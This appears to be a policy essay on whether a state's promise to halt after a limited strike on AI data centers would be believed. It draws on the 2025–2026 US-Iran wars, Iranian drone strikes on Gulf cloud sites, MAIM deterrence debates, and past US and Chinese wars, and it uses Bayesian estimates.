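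As early as December, Araghchi wrote that his generals' restraint was the only reason American bases in the region were still standing, and that it "should not be mistaken for weakness." In *Dr. Araghchis article in the Wall Street Journal* the next month, Araghchi (2026) warned that Iran would not hold back again, and that the next war would engulf the region and last far longer than its planners imagined. His warning proved correct when Iran fired on all six Gulf Arab monarchies on the first day of the war and soon closed the Strait of Hormuz to its enemies' shipping. Ewers and Tabatabai agree with Trump that no one had expected attacks of such speed and intensity.

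Araghchi's threat was hard to believe for the same reasons that an attacker's promise to stop is. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and his country's latest behavior was at odds with the threat. If American leaders discounted his words because of what Iran did in June 2025, they were judging it by its past conduct, which current-calculus theory says leaders don't do. But they may simply have thought that Iran lacked the missiles to carry out the threat.

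Whether Iran chose restraint in June 2025 is also uncertain. Chatham House considers it clear by now that Iran did, since it showed in 2026 how much more it could do. That inference relies on hindsight, because Iran had spent part of the time in between rebuilding its missile forces, and a government fighting to survive will use weapons that it would save in a smaller war.

The outcome is still discouraging for a country deciding how to answer a limited strike. Iran's light retaliation in June 2025 probably made it easier for Trump to call a ceasefire the same day, but it may also have led him to expect weaker retaliation for the next attack. Hard-liners in Tehran are convinced it did. In August 2026 the news agency Fars, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, argued that Iran had invited both wars by showing flexibility beforehand, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Chatham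 House's *Iran’s calculus* describes a shift in Tehran from reactive restraint to deliberate unpredictability, in which Iran inflicts harm and takes risks that it used to avoid.

### From the April ceasefire to December 2026

After 38 days of war, the two countries agreed on April 7 to a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. The Islamic Republic was still in power, with Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader. Oil, which had cost $60 to $70 a barrel before the war, had peaked at nearly $140. Stopping in April was weaker evidence of American restraint than stopping in June 2025, because even a president determined to continue had strong reasons to stop.

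In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that called for 60 days without fighting. The United States would lift its naval blockade, ships would again pass freely through the strait, and Iran would receive a $300 billion reconstruction package backed by Washington and the Gulf states. The memorandum left the future of the nuclear program to later talks.

According to The Wall Street Journal (2026), Iran's hard-liners thought the agreement was probably a ploy to relieve the world economy and buy time for a bigger attack, and they spent the next two months preparing for one. Within two weeks an Iranian projectile had hit a cargo ship in the strait. Days of strikes and counterstrikes followed before the two sides agreed to halt (Reuters, *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says*, 2026). The halt did not last, and Iranian authorities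 counted American attacks on 95 places in ten days in July. In August an Iranian official said that nobody was discussing extending the 60 days.

Each government accuses the other of wrecking the memorandum. The hard-liners' disbelief probably contributed, because a government that sees a truce as a trap will keep its hold on the strait and continue arming, which its opponent will take as bad faith. According to the Institute for the Study of War, President Masoud Pezeshkian had persuaded the new supreme leader to approve the agreement, and its failure strengthened the commanders who oppose any concession. Fortune (2026) reported that by late August Iran's leaders had little faith in any deal with Trump and may have been expecting another assault as soon as the United States had replaced its interceptor missiles.

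*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that after his party's heavy losses in the November midterm elections, Trump gave his clearest hint so far that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting. In early December the talks were stalled, the American blockade continued, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March. "There is no trust," Araghchi told a Qatari television station on December 6. He said that every time Iran negotiated with the Americans, they had either started a war or broken their own agreements (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

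One war can't show how much the June stop should have counted as evidence of future restraint. An observer who gave another limited strike an 80 percent chance would expect to be wrong one time in five, and this could have been that time. The case is stronger evidence against the idea that such a record reassures an adversary. The stop was recent, came from a position of strength, and involved the same president, opponent and dispute, yet Iran's leaders spent the following months preparing for another attack.

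Other governments now have both episodes to consider, and for a neutral observer, as in the earlier Bayesian example, the failure to stop in 2026 outweighs the restraint in 2025. Governments with no serious quarrel with Washington may treat both episodes as peculiar to Iran. A government that expects an American strike will probably look at the timing, since both wars began while Iran was in talks with the United States.

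A future target can compare what Iran got for its two responses. After retaliating lightly in June 2025, Iran got a ceasefire without terms and, eight months later, a second war. After closing the Strait of Hormuz and firing on the Gulf states, it got an offer of $300 billion. It had to weigh that offer against at least 1,700 civilian deaths, up to 3.2 million people driven from their homes, and promises of relief that soon fell apart. The second war might have come whatever Iran did in June, so this is a crude comparison, but it still gives a future target a reason to hit back hard and early, even if the attacker says its strikes are over.

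## What a strike on AI infrastructure would leave unsettled

On the second day of the 2026 war, Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The damage gives some idea of what bombing a data center achieves, but Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. An attacker with that aim would have to consider what the project had left after losing the buildings, because whatever survived could become a reason to bomb again.

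### The attacks on Amazon

Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates on March 1 and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power. Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that one can fail without taking down the others, and the drones disabled two of them. The strikes disrupted about 60 cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and caused outages in banking and payments.

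Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The US military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes. The military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Oddly, by Amazon's account, the Bahrain site was the only one that no drone hit directly.

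Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards followed up with a list of targets that named dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2, according to Georgia Tech. In July, as the June memorandum was falling apart, the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Both accounts rely on Iran's word, and Iran had an interest in exaggerating the attacks.

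Georgia Tech cites a newspaper report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah on March 11. That site served a bank, so the strike is no better a guide to an attack on an AI project than Iran's strikes on data centers were.

In mid-September the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline and Amazon had set no date for finishing repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions, but some in both countries had permanently lost theirs, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Keeping copies at several sites in one region protects customers against a fire or a power cut at one of them, but it fails when an attack destroys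 more than one, as CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out.

### Why they are a poor precedent

The data centers were among many targets in several Gulf states that Iran attacked with drones and missiles in response to the strikes that had killed Khamenei the day before. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran as hard as they chose to, so the loss of three Amazon buildings could not start a war, and no one can say what it would have led to in peacetime. Iran also made no promise to stop after hitting the data centers, so nobody in Washington or Abu Dhabi had to decide whether to believe one.

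The buildings were also in small countries that host American companies and forces. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* observes that most American and Chinese data centers will instead be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A missile that hit a campus in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would hit the territory of a nuclear power, whose government would have to consider its response before it knew whether more missiles were coming.

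Iran also had a different purpose. It wanted to punish the United States and the partners that helped it, and burning a data center served that purpose whether or not Amazon later rebuilt it. An attacker trying to prevent superintelligence needs the strike to stop the project, or at least make it fall behind.

The physical lessons apply better. Drones can disable a large data center, and the owner may need more than half a year to restore it. That repair time is an uncertain guide to other cases, because Amazon was repairing commercial sites in a region where the fighting had not ended, and it could serve its customers from elsewhere. A government that thought its survival depended on a data center would work faster.

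### Proposals to stop a rival's AI project

Serious discussion of such a strike has moved closer to government. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the center's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, he assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, and considers what the United States and China might do. One recommendation is that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI.

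Stokes does not mention military strikes in the report's executive summary or introduction, but press accounts say the body of the report discusses them. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Wilkins also reports that Stokes suggests a state that had fallen behind could try infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Other coverage says Stokes asks the government to consider strikes before China reaches AGI, while weighing the risk of a general war.

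Even by these accounts, Stokes wants officials to study a strike as an option and has not called for one. Wilkins's headline reflects that distinction, but the article's opening does not, since it describes the idea as to "simply bomb their data centers." The recommendations also include preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft or reverse engineering would narrow the gap between the two countries without a strike, so China would not have to judge whether more strikes were coming.

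The kind of exercise Stokes recommends would have to cover the aftermath of the strike as well as the decision to launch it. Officials would need to know what the strike had destroyed, how soon China could replace it, and what they would do when China began to rebuild.

### What survives when the building does not

A strike on a data center destroys chips, cooling equipment, power connections and the building around them. These are expensive, and some are scarce. But the product of training is a file containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

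Developers also save snapshots during training, so that a breakdown loses only the work done since the last one. A snapshot with everything needed to resume training is several times larger than the weights alone, but a company can still send it to another city. The Gulf customers who lost their data permanently had every copy in the area under attack. Any developer that considers itself a target has had since March to learn from their loss.

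Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could also continue training at other facilities after losing the first ones, spread a training run over several places, or put data centers underground. Splitting a run between distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and developers have so far preferred to concentrate the machines for their largest projects. After an attack, they would be more willing to accept that difficulty.

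How much this matters depends on when the strike happens. Before training, a project has its plans, staff and chips, and a strike takes away the chips. After training, it also has the model's weights. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so the owner could keep using it on whatever machines were left, though perhaps on a smaller scale than it wanted.

A limited strike on AI infrastructure would leave the researchers and their knowledge intact. An attacker could also target the researchers, the factories that make the chips, or the electricity supply. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes energy infrastructure among the targets that great powers might strike under the theory of mutual sabotage. But a power plant also serves homes and hospitals, and a chip factory may be in a third country. An attacker that wanted to destroy the most durable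 parts of an AI project would therefore have to go beyond a limited strike.

### How long the delay would be

A strike also cannot destroy machines that have not been built yet. According to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI computing in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's economic output, and worldwide spending will be almost $1 trillion. At that rate of growth, most of the machines the industry will own in two or three years do not exist yet.

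Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and construction continues on schedule after an attack. Measured relative to the stock just before the attack, the stock after *t* years would be 2*ᵗ* without an attack. If the attack destroys a fraction *f* of the initial stock, it would be 2*ᵗ* − *f* instead. The table shows how long this would delay a project, depending on how much computing power the project needs.

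| Computing power the project needs | Delay if the attack destroys half the stock | Delay if it destroys 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the country had on the day of the attack | 7 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much | 4 months | 6 months |
| Four times as much | 2 months | 3½ months |

The doubling time is invented, but a longer one would lengthen every delay in proportion without changing the pattern. Hitting 90 percent of the stock instead of half means striking many more sites, yet it adds only four months to the delay in the first row and less in the others. The further off the project is, the less time it loses, because most of its machines will have been built after the attack by the time it is ready.

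Real delays could be longer because private investors may not carry on as planned. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI was to be the first tenant of a complex designed to draw 5 gigawatts, but in September it had still not signed a lease, according to Hindustan Times. The war may not be the only reason it had not signed, and the Modern War Institute finds that security worries have not fully scared investors away from Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government could replace the private money if it thought the project vital.

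The second reason is the supply of chips. A country that makes its own chips, or has priority at another country's factories, can replace those it loses, but one that relies on imports under export controls may have trouble doing so. The Emirates, for example, spent years persuading the US government to sell them the most advanced chips. An attack on the factories themselves would delay everyone who buys from them, and would do the most harm before a country had accumulated the chips it needed.

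One researcher simulated these effects together, allowing for software improvements that let developers do more with the same chips, and estimated that an attack would cause a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if it came in the last year before superintelligence. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites. The delay would be shorter if the government under attack took over the surviving chips and gave them to its leading developer. These figures depend heavily on forecasts of chip production and software progress, and they assume that the attacked country keeps developing AI.

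In the same simulation, the most effective campaign by a wide margin was one that kept destroying new data centers as they came online, because the country could replace its losses quickly. In the simple example, to hold the country at a tenth of its original stock, the attacker would have to destroy about as many new machines in the first year as it did on the first night, and twice as many in the second. A single strike only delays the buildup, so a government that wants more than a delay has to keep bombing.

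How long a delay would satisfy an attacker depends on what it fears. If it fears coming second, a few months might be enough. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, so a seven-month delay could change who leads. An attacker content with that could hit its targets and stop. If it fears that superintelligence would be catastrophic whoever built it, or that its rival would dominate it sooner or later, it would face the same threat once the rival rebuilt. Both attackers could name the same data centers and make the same announcement, so the rival could not tell from the announcement which one it faced.

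### Counting what is left

After a strike, the attacker has to find out how well it worked. Satellites can show a collapsed roof, and a site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but satellites cannot show whether someone copied the model's weights the week before. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, outsiders at least knew roughly how much enriched uranium was missing, because inspectors had measured it. Weights are harder to account for than uranium because whoever has them can make as many copies as they like.

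The results of a strike are harder to assess when there are many sites. If an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of disabling each of 20 sites, it has only a 36 percent chance of disabling all of them. On average, one would survive. The attacker would then have to judge whether the surviving site was big enough to matter, and whether there were other sites it hadn't known about.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could see enough of a developer's work even before an attack. Developers might conceal data centers or distribute their work, and a rival watching an open project might still misjudge what its AI could do. An attack would give developers new reasons to hide. Some would be protecting a weapon and others only their property, and a rival couldn't tell which from outside.

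The attacker may bomb again because it can't rule out a surviving project, or it may stop because it has hit everything it could find. Running out of known targets is one of the reasons for stopping that provide no evidence about its aims.

### Red lines and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney were criticizing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Most of the debate over MAIM is about whether a threat of sabotage would deter anyone, but parts of it also bear on when sabotage would end.

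Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a government knows when missiles are flying toward it. Wildeford and Delaney find no comparable trigger in AI development, which advances in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Stokes likewise allows that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. An attacker that cannot say which step provoked the strike will also have trouble saying which steps the other country may take afterward. A promise not to strike again if the other country does not rebuild is already vague when the target is an enrichment plant. It is vaguer for a data center, because the same chips can serve banks or train a model. A ban on rebuilding could therefore cover most of a modern economy's computing or almost none of it.

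A commenter replying to Wildeford and Delaney's article, writing as part of the team behind MAIM, proposes drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems carrying out fully automated AI research. The commenter argues that such an effort would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Governments could add other red lines and explain them to one another through official and unofficial talks.

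Automated AI research is a better trigger than "superintelligence" because it is something people do, not a level of ability that somebody has to measure. It would also allow a narrower promise, since the attacker could object only to automated research and leave ordinary data centers alone. But developers can hand research over to AI gradually, and somebody would have to decide how much human involvement is enough for a project to be permitted. The evidence would be inside the company's computers, where satellites couldn't detect it.

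Wildeford and Delaney point out that a strike might not stop AI progress, because developers can rebuild, relocate and fortify. The commenter agrees that this could happen but replies that governments should work to prevent it. Today's largest projects are vulnerable because they need so many chips in one place. Countries that valued the stability this vulnerability creates might agree to keep their chips concentrated, disclose how much computing power they have and where it is, and not fortify it.

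That answer is more plausible before a strike than after one. Two governments that have never bombed each other's data centers might each accept leaving their own exposed if the other does the same. A government that has just lost several would be leaving the next ones exposed to the country that destroyed the first. If it builds them underground instead, the attacker will find it harder to tell what they are for and to destroy them later, which gives the attacker a reason to strike during construction.

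## Whether a promise to stop after hitting AI infrastructure would be believed

No country has bombed another's data center to stop an AI project, so we have to use other cases, mostly wars over land or weapons, to judge whether a government would believe an attacker who promised to stop after one such strike. In one hypothetical case, the United States destroys a large AI data center in China with conventional missiles. Within the hour, the president tells Beijing that the site was the only target and that the United States will do nothing more unless China retaliates. In a second case, China destroys a data center campus in Virginia and Xi Jinping makes the same promise to Washington.

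### The American record as Beijing would see it

Chinese officials would probably start with what Donald Trump has done before. In April 2017, while Trump was hosting Xi for dinner in Florida, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response to a nerve-agent attack, and then stopped. In April 2018 it joined Britain and France in striking three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons, and stopped after one night. It also stopped after bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but eight months later it joined Israel in a war that killed Iran's leader.

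The Syrian strikes are weak evidence of limited aims, because even an ambitious president would have had reason to stop. Russian forces were stationed in Syria, and more bombing could have won the United States little that it wanted there. The halt to the strikes on Iran in June 2025 was better evidence until the second war undermined it. A Chinese official who remembered that both attacks on Iran came during negotiations would be wary of a message saying that the strike was over and proposing talks.

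Chinese leaders have not said publicly what they conclude from these episodes. They may think American conduct toward Syria or Iran is a poor guide to how Washington would treat a nuclear power. But an American president could gain little from that argument, because it would give Chinese leaders reason to disregard the reassuring parts of the record as well as the alarming ones.

### China's withdrawals from India and Vietnam

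Washington would have less evidence for judging whether China would keep such a promise, and all of it is old. China invaded India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and both times withdrew without being driven out.

The 1962 war between China and India grew out of a Himalayan border dispute. Mastro (2012), in *The Great Divide*, counts 43 strong points that India set up in the disputed western sector in the three years before the war. China attacked on October 20 and proposed talks four days later. India refused because, Mastro argues, its leaders thought the offer insincere and feared that agreeing to talk under attack would look weak and encourage China to press harder. The fighting died down for about three weeks, until Indian troops resumed their attacks and China launched a second, much larger offensive. On November 21, China announced a ceasefire and a withdrawal to 20 kilometers from the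 line of actual control. It gave up the territory it had captured in the east but kept Aksai Chin, the western plateau that carries its road between Xinjiang and Tibet.

Historians disagree about why China stopped fighting India in 1962. At a book launch published by the Brookings Institution as *JFK's Forgotten Crisis* (2015), Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, pointed to American help for India. At the end of October, the United States and Britain had begun an airlift, with eight jets landing in India each day. On November 19, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked President Kennedy for 350 combat aircraft and their crews. Kennedy sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, and China stopped 36 hours after Nehru's letter arrived. Business Standard's *America's role in 1962* finds Riedel convincing when he argues that Kennedy would have sent fighters. The Indian Defence Review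 also cites possible outside intervention and denies that the withdrawal was "a magnanimous gesture." But Riedel said that nobody knows whether China had always meant to stop, because its records are closed.

Chinese histories published in the 1990s give a different account, in which military planners proposed a unilateral halt and withdrawal before the first attack, partly because of difficulties at home. If that is right, the stop was largely a choice. Their writers were selective, however, and had reason to make the war look well controlled. Nehru's letter was secret, so it probably did not influence Beijing, but the airlift was hard to miss, and snow was about to close the passes that supplied the Chinese troops. The explanations are also compatible, since a government may plan a short war because it expects a long one to bring in the Americans.

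China's withdrawal did not reassure Kennedy or India. According to the Brookings Institution transcript, Kennedy did not know whether another war would start a year later. Riedel also said that when India tested nuclear weapons decades later, it gave the 1962 war as its main reason for needing them. India based its policy on the attack and gave China little credit for withdrawing, much as Mercer's theory would predict. India also had good reason to be cautious, because the lull in October had lasted less than a month.

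China invaded Vietnam on February 17, 1979, after Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and overrun Cambodia, a Chinese ally. Deng Xiaoping had told President Carter of the plan the month before, according to Time's *A Nervous China Invades Vietnam*, which puts the invading force at nearly 250,000. China said at the start that it wanted none of Vietnam's territory and would go back to defending its own border. Its troops fought their way to Lang Son and began to withdraw on March 6, according to *Strategy in Regional Conflict*. This is the closest China has come to making a limited-aims promise in advance and keeping it.

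China's stop also has several explanations. Gin, a US Army major, concludes in a thesis on the war that China secured its operational objectives and then left quickly, though its army had performed poorly. Zhang writes in *China's 1979 War with Vietnam* that scholars generally agree the war went worse than China expected, which suggests that losses hastened its departure. The Hoover Institution points to the danger of a second front against the Soviet Union. Kelly (2024) examines how Deng reconciled the invasion with his new program of economic reform, which stressed peace and stability. A long war would have been much harder to reconcile with that program.

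China kept its promise to withdraw its troops from Vietnam but went on hurting the country by other means. Zhang (2015), in *Deng Xiaoping and China's Invasion of Vietnam*, describes a 29-day war that set off a decade of conflict, and *China's Pedagogic War with Vietnam* (2016) calls the invasion the opening blow of a decade-long effort to punish Vietnam. A government that had just lost a data center would worry that the attacker could likewise keep a promise to fire no more missiles and turn to the quieter methods that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, such as tampering with training runs.

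### The premises in both directions

The table applies the five premises of the argument from past restraint to each version of the scenario.

| Premise | The United States strikes China | China strikes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier stop was a choice | Probably in June 2025, less clearly in Syria | Disputed for both wars |
| The other side takes it as a lasting trait | Unlikely since February 2026 | India did not |
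| The same decision-maker is in charge | Yes, until Trump leaves office | No |
| The new case is like the old ones | No, since neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons | No, since both were land wars with neighbors that had none |
| Keeping the record is worth more than going on | Depends on how decisive AI turns out to be | Depends on the same thing |

Neither country's record makes such a promise believable. The American record is recent and was set by the president who would be making the promise, but in the latest case he failed to stop. China has no such recent failure, but its record was set by Mao and Deng, who are dead. If Renshon and colleagues are right that reputations belong to the leaders who make the decisions, much of China's may not carry over to Xi, who ordered neither withdrawal.

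American and Chinese motives also differ. The United States leads in AI, so an American strike could look like an attempt to keep a monopoly, and a government with that aim would have to keep striking. China may have less reason to strike. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to use faster. CNAS similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. If China struck anyway, Washington would have to conclude that it had misjudged how much Beijing cared about AGI, and would have less confidence in its other estimates of Chinese aims.

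### Why the other side might believe it

Data centers have fixed, known locations. Both governments would know within minutes if a missile hit a second one, so the attacker could not break its promise unnoticed. India's promise in May 2025 broke down in a dispute over drones that Pakistan denied launching. A second missile strike on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be much harder to dispute.

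Fear of nuclear retaliation also gives an attacker a reason to stop, whatever its aims. James Fearon, in another essay in the collection, argues that AGI will not make any country invulnerable to nuclear weapons. Even if air defenses improved enormously, a threatened state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or launch them from underwater drones near its ports. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities therefore remains dangerous to invade, and can resist coercion over anything it considers vital. Mueller adds that some attacks are small enough to carry little or no nuclear risk, but nobody can be sure beforehand where the threshold lies.

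That uncertainty discourages a long campaign more than it discourages one further strike. Suppose each additional strike has a 3 percent chance of provoking a nuclear response. Twenty more strikes would then carry a 46 percent chance, which hardly any government would accept. A country that had lost a data center could therefore be fairly confident that the attacker would not try to destroy its whole AI industry, but it could still expect another strike.

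The attacker may also lack the means for a long campaign. Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons (in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If so, the attacker would probably stop, but stopping would reveal little about what it wanted.

The best argument from incentives for believing such a promise is that both countries will need to be believed again. They bargain with each other over Taiwan, trade and nuclear forces, and dozens of other governments watch how those bargains turn out. Either country would face the consequences of a broken promise in almost every later negotiation.

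Fearon's argument also reduces the temptation to continue. If AGI cannot give a country the power to conquer or dictate to a nuclear-armed rival, then destroying a second or third data center benefits the attacker less than it may appear to. CNAS agrees that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost. An attacker that accepted this would find it easy to stop, but it would also have had little reason to bomb the first data center, so the strike suggests that its leaders do not accept it.

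### Why it might not

A government that has bombed a nuclear power's homeland has shown that it considers the stakes enormous, and it may believe that its own survival depends on the outcome. Neither Syria's chemical weapons nor a Himalayan border dispute threatened the attacker's survival. The attackers gave up little by comparison when they stopped early in those cases, so their restraint provides little evidence about what they would do in this one.

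The project may also survive the strike, because the owner can rebuild and may have copies of the model's weights elsewhere. Even an attacker that sincerely promised to stop could find out a month later that training had resumed at a second site. It would then face the same choice as before the strike, but with much of the diplomatic damage already done.

Delay is harder to tolerate if a lead compounds. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, expects progress to speed up as AI systems that work faster than people do more of the research. A rival that gets slightly ahead could then pull further ahead each month. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it. After a first strike, the country that lost the data center has strong reason to hurry, and the attacker knows that it may soon lose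 its chance to interfere. This is the same commitment problem as before, except that power shifts over months instead of years.

A fast transition would also lower the value of being trusted, because a government that expects to dominate everyone, or to be dominated, has little use for a good reputation afterward. In the repeated-game example, the future value of a record fell from 9 to 1.5 when the weight on the next period fell from 0.9 to 0.6. A one-in-three chance, in each period, that superintelligence will make other countries' trust irrelevant would lower the weight by the same amount.

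Whether the promise would be believed therefore depends largely on how quickly AI changes the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment when one country could impose its will. In that case reputations keep their value and the attacker can safely wait. He concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief even if they were wrong. The country that lost the data center would have to judge which view the attacker's leaders held, and the attack would suggest that they feared a sudden leap.

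### What the promise would be worth in numbers

In the earlier Bayesian example, one informative stop left a neutral observer 83 percent confident that the attacker had limited aims. Suppose that, with the stakes this high, even an attacker with limited aims would stop only 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it would keep striking if the project had survived, and that an ambitious one would stop 5 percent of the time. The chance that the attacker keeps its promise is then 0.83 × 0.60 + 0.17 × 0.05, or about 50 percent. The table shows which assumptions affect this result most.

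| Assumption changed | Chance that the attacker stops |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| No record, so belief in limited aims is 50% | 33% |
| Perfect record, so belief in limited aims is 100% | 60% |
| A striker with limited aims stops 95% of the time | 79% |
| A striker with limited aims stops 30% of the time | 26% |
| An ambitious striker stops 20% of the time | 53% |
| Fear of nuclear war makes both stop, 95% and 90% of the time | 94% |

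The estimated chance that the attacker would stop depends most on how often an attacker with limited aims would stop in this situation. A ten-point change in that assumption changes the estimate by about eight points. A ten-point change in the belief that the attacker's aims are limited changes it by five or six, and a ten-point change in an ambitious attacker's chance of stopping changes it by less than two. Even a perfect record can't raise the estimate above 60 percent, because the record is evidence about aims, and the main doubt is whether an attacker with limited aims would stop. The record also hardly matters in the last row, where fear of nuclear war is assumed to stop nearly everyone. An observer with no record to consult would still put the chance at about 93 percent.

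The figure of 83 percent is generous to the United States. Chinese officials have seen it stop twice in Syria and once in Iran, and then go to war with Iran. If they started out neutral and gave all three stops the same weight, their belief in limited American aims would be 87 percent even after the second war, and they would put the chance of a stop at 53 percent. If they thought that almost any president would have stopped in Syria, the belief would fall to 25 percent and the chance of a stop to 19 percent. The judgment about Syria matters so much because two of the three stops in this record happened there.

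China does somewhat better by the same method. Suppose American officials also start out neutral and decide that 90 percent of ambitious governments would have withdrawn in both 1962 and 1979 too. Leaving aside the lull in October 1962, they would put the chance that China's aims are limited at 53 percent and the chance that it would stop at 34 percent. China's record is old and proves almost nothing, but it still helps more than the recent American record, which ends badly. Real officials on either side are unlikely to start out neutral, so both figures are probably too high.

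These figures are also too high because they all assume that the strike itself provides no new evidence about aims, but ambitious governments are probably more likely to order one. If a government with limited aims would strike in 5 percent of such crises and an ambitious one in 20 percent, the strike alone should lower an observer's belief in limited aims from 83 to 54 percent. The chance of a stop then falls from 50 to 35 percent, even before accounting for whether the project survived.

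These inputs are invented, and nobody has data to replace them. Under most of them, each government should give the other's promise no better than an even chance of holding. The main exception is when fear of nuclear war restrains everyone, but a country that relies on that fear for its safety does not need the promise.

### Asking for less trust

Since a record of restraint can add so little credibility, the attacker would have to give the other side something else to rely on. It could state before any strike what would end the attacks. Brundage recommends a range of responses to dangerous AI projects, each with a clearly specified trigger. He distinguishes threatening force against a country that has broken defined safety standards from a preemptive strike that happens partly because no standards exist. A state that had published its standard would find it harder to expand its aims during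 the attacks, because everyone could see the change.

Mueller notes two drawbacks of stating limits precisely. An opponent can go right up to a published line without crossing it, and leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide later. But giving up that freedom would make the statement reassuring, since a vague one would still leave an ambitious attacker free to go further.

The attacker could also accept inspection in place of further strikes. Brundage describes a form of accounting in which a country shows what its large stocks of chips are doing, so that the amount of unaccounted-for computing power, or "dark compute," shrinks to an acceptable level. Special hardware could confirm, without revealing an AI system's contents, that the system had not changed in certain ways. These checks would ease the attacker's doubt about whether the project has survived.

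Governments would have to build a verification system well before they needed it. Brundage observes that past arms control agreements with serious verification took years of research and negotiation. A country that has just been bombed is also unlikely to welcome inspectors, since their findings could be used to choose the next targets. Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency within weeks of the June 2025 strikes. An attacker's offer would be more believable if it opened its own data centers on the same terms, because inspection would hurt it most if it were secretly trying to get ahead in AI.

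Another way to reassure a rival is to leave something valuable exposed to punishment. Mueller says this can work if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. The United States would find this difficult to arrange because many private companies own its data centers and much of the system is redundant. A country that is behind might also welcome losing its own data centers if it could destroy its rival's, a trade that Mueller and two colleagues have compared to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess. A trailing China could therefore hardly reassure Washington by leaving its own sites open to attack.

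The two governments have better ways to pass messages than they had a year ago. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. In September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. After a strike, such a channel could carry the promise quickly. It might also help with covert attacks, which Mueller considers much harder to attribute than missiles. If a cooling system failed at another Chinese data center the following week, Beijing would want to know whether it was an accident, and Washington could use the channel to deny involvement. Beijing might not believe the denial, though. India and Pakistan had a working hotline in May 2025 and still fought for three more days.

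Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise never to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem alone, and treats the pledge as a base for further measures. The pledge would make a first strike more damaging to the government that ordered it. But if that government struck anyway and then promised to stop, it would be asking the other side to believe a new promise just after it had broken the first.

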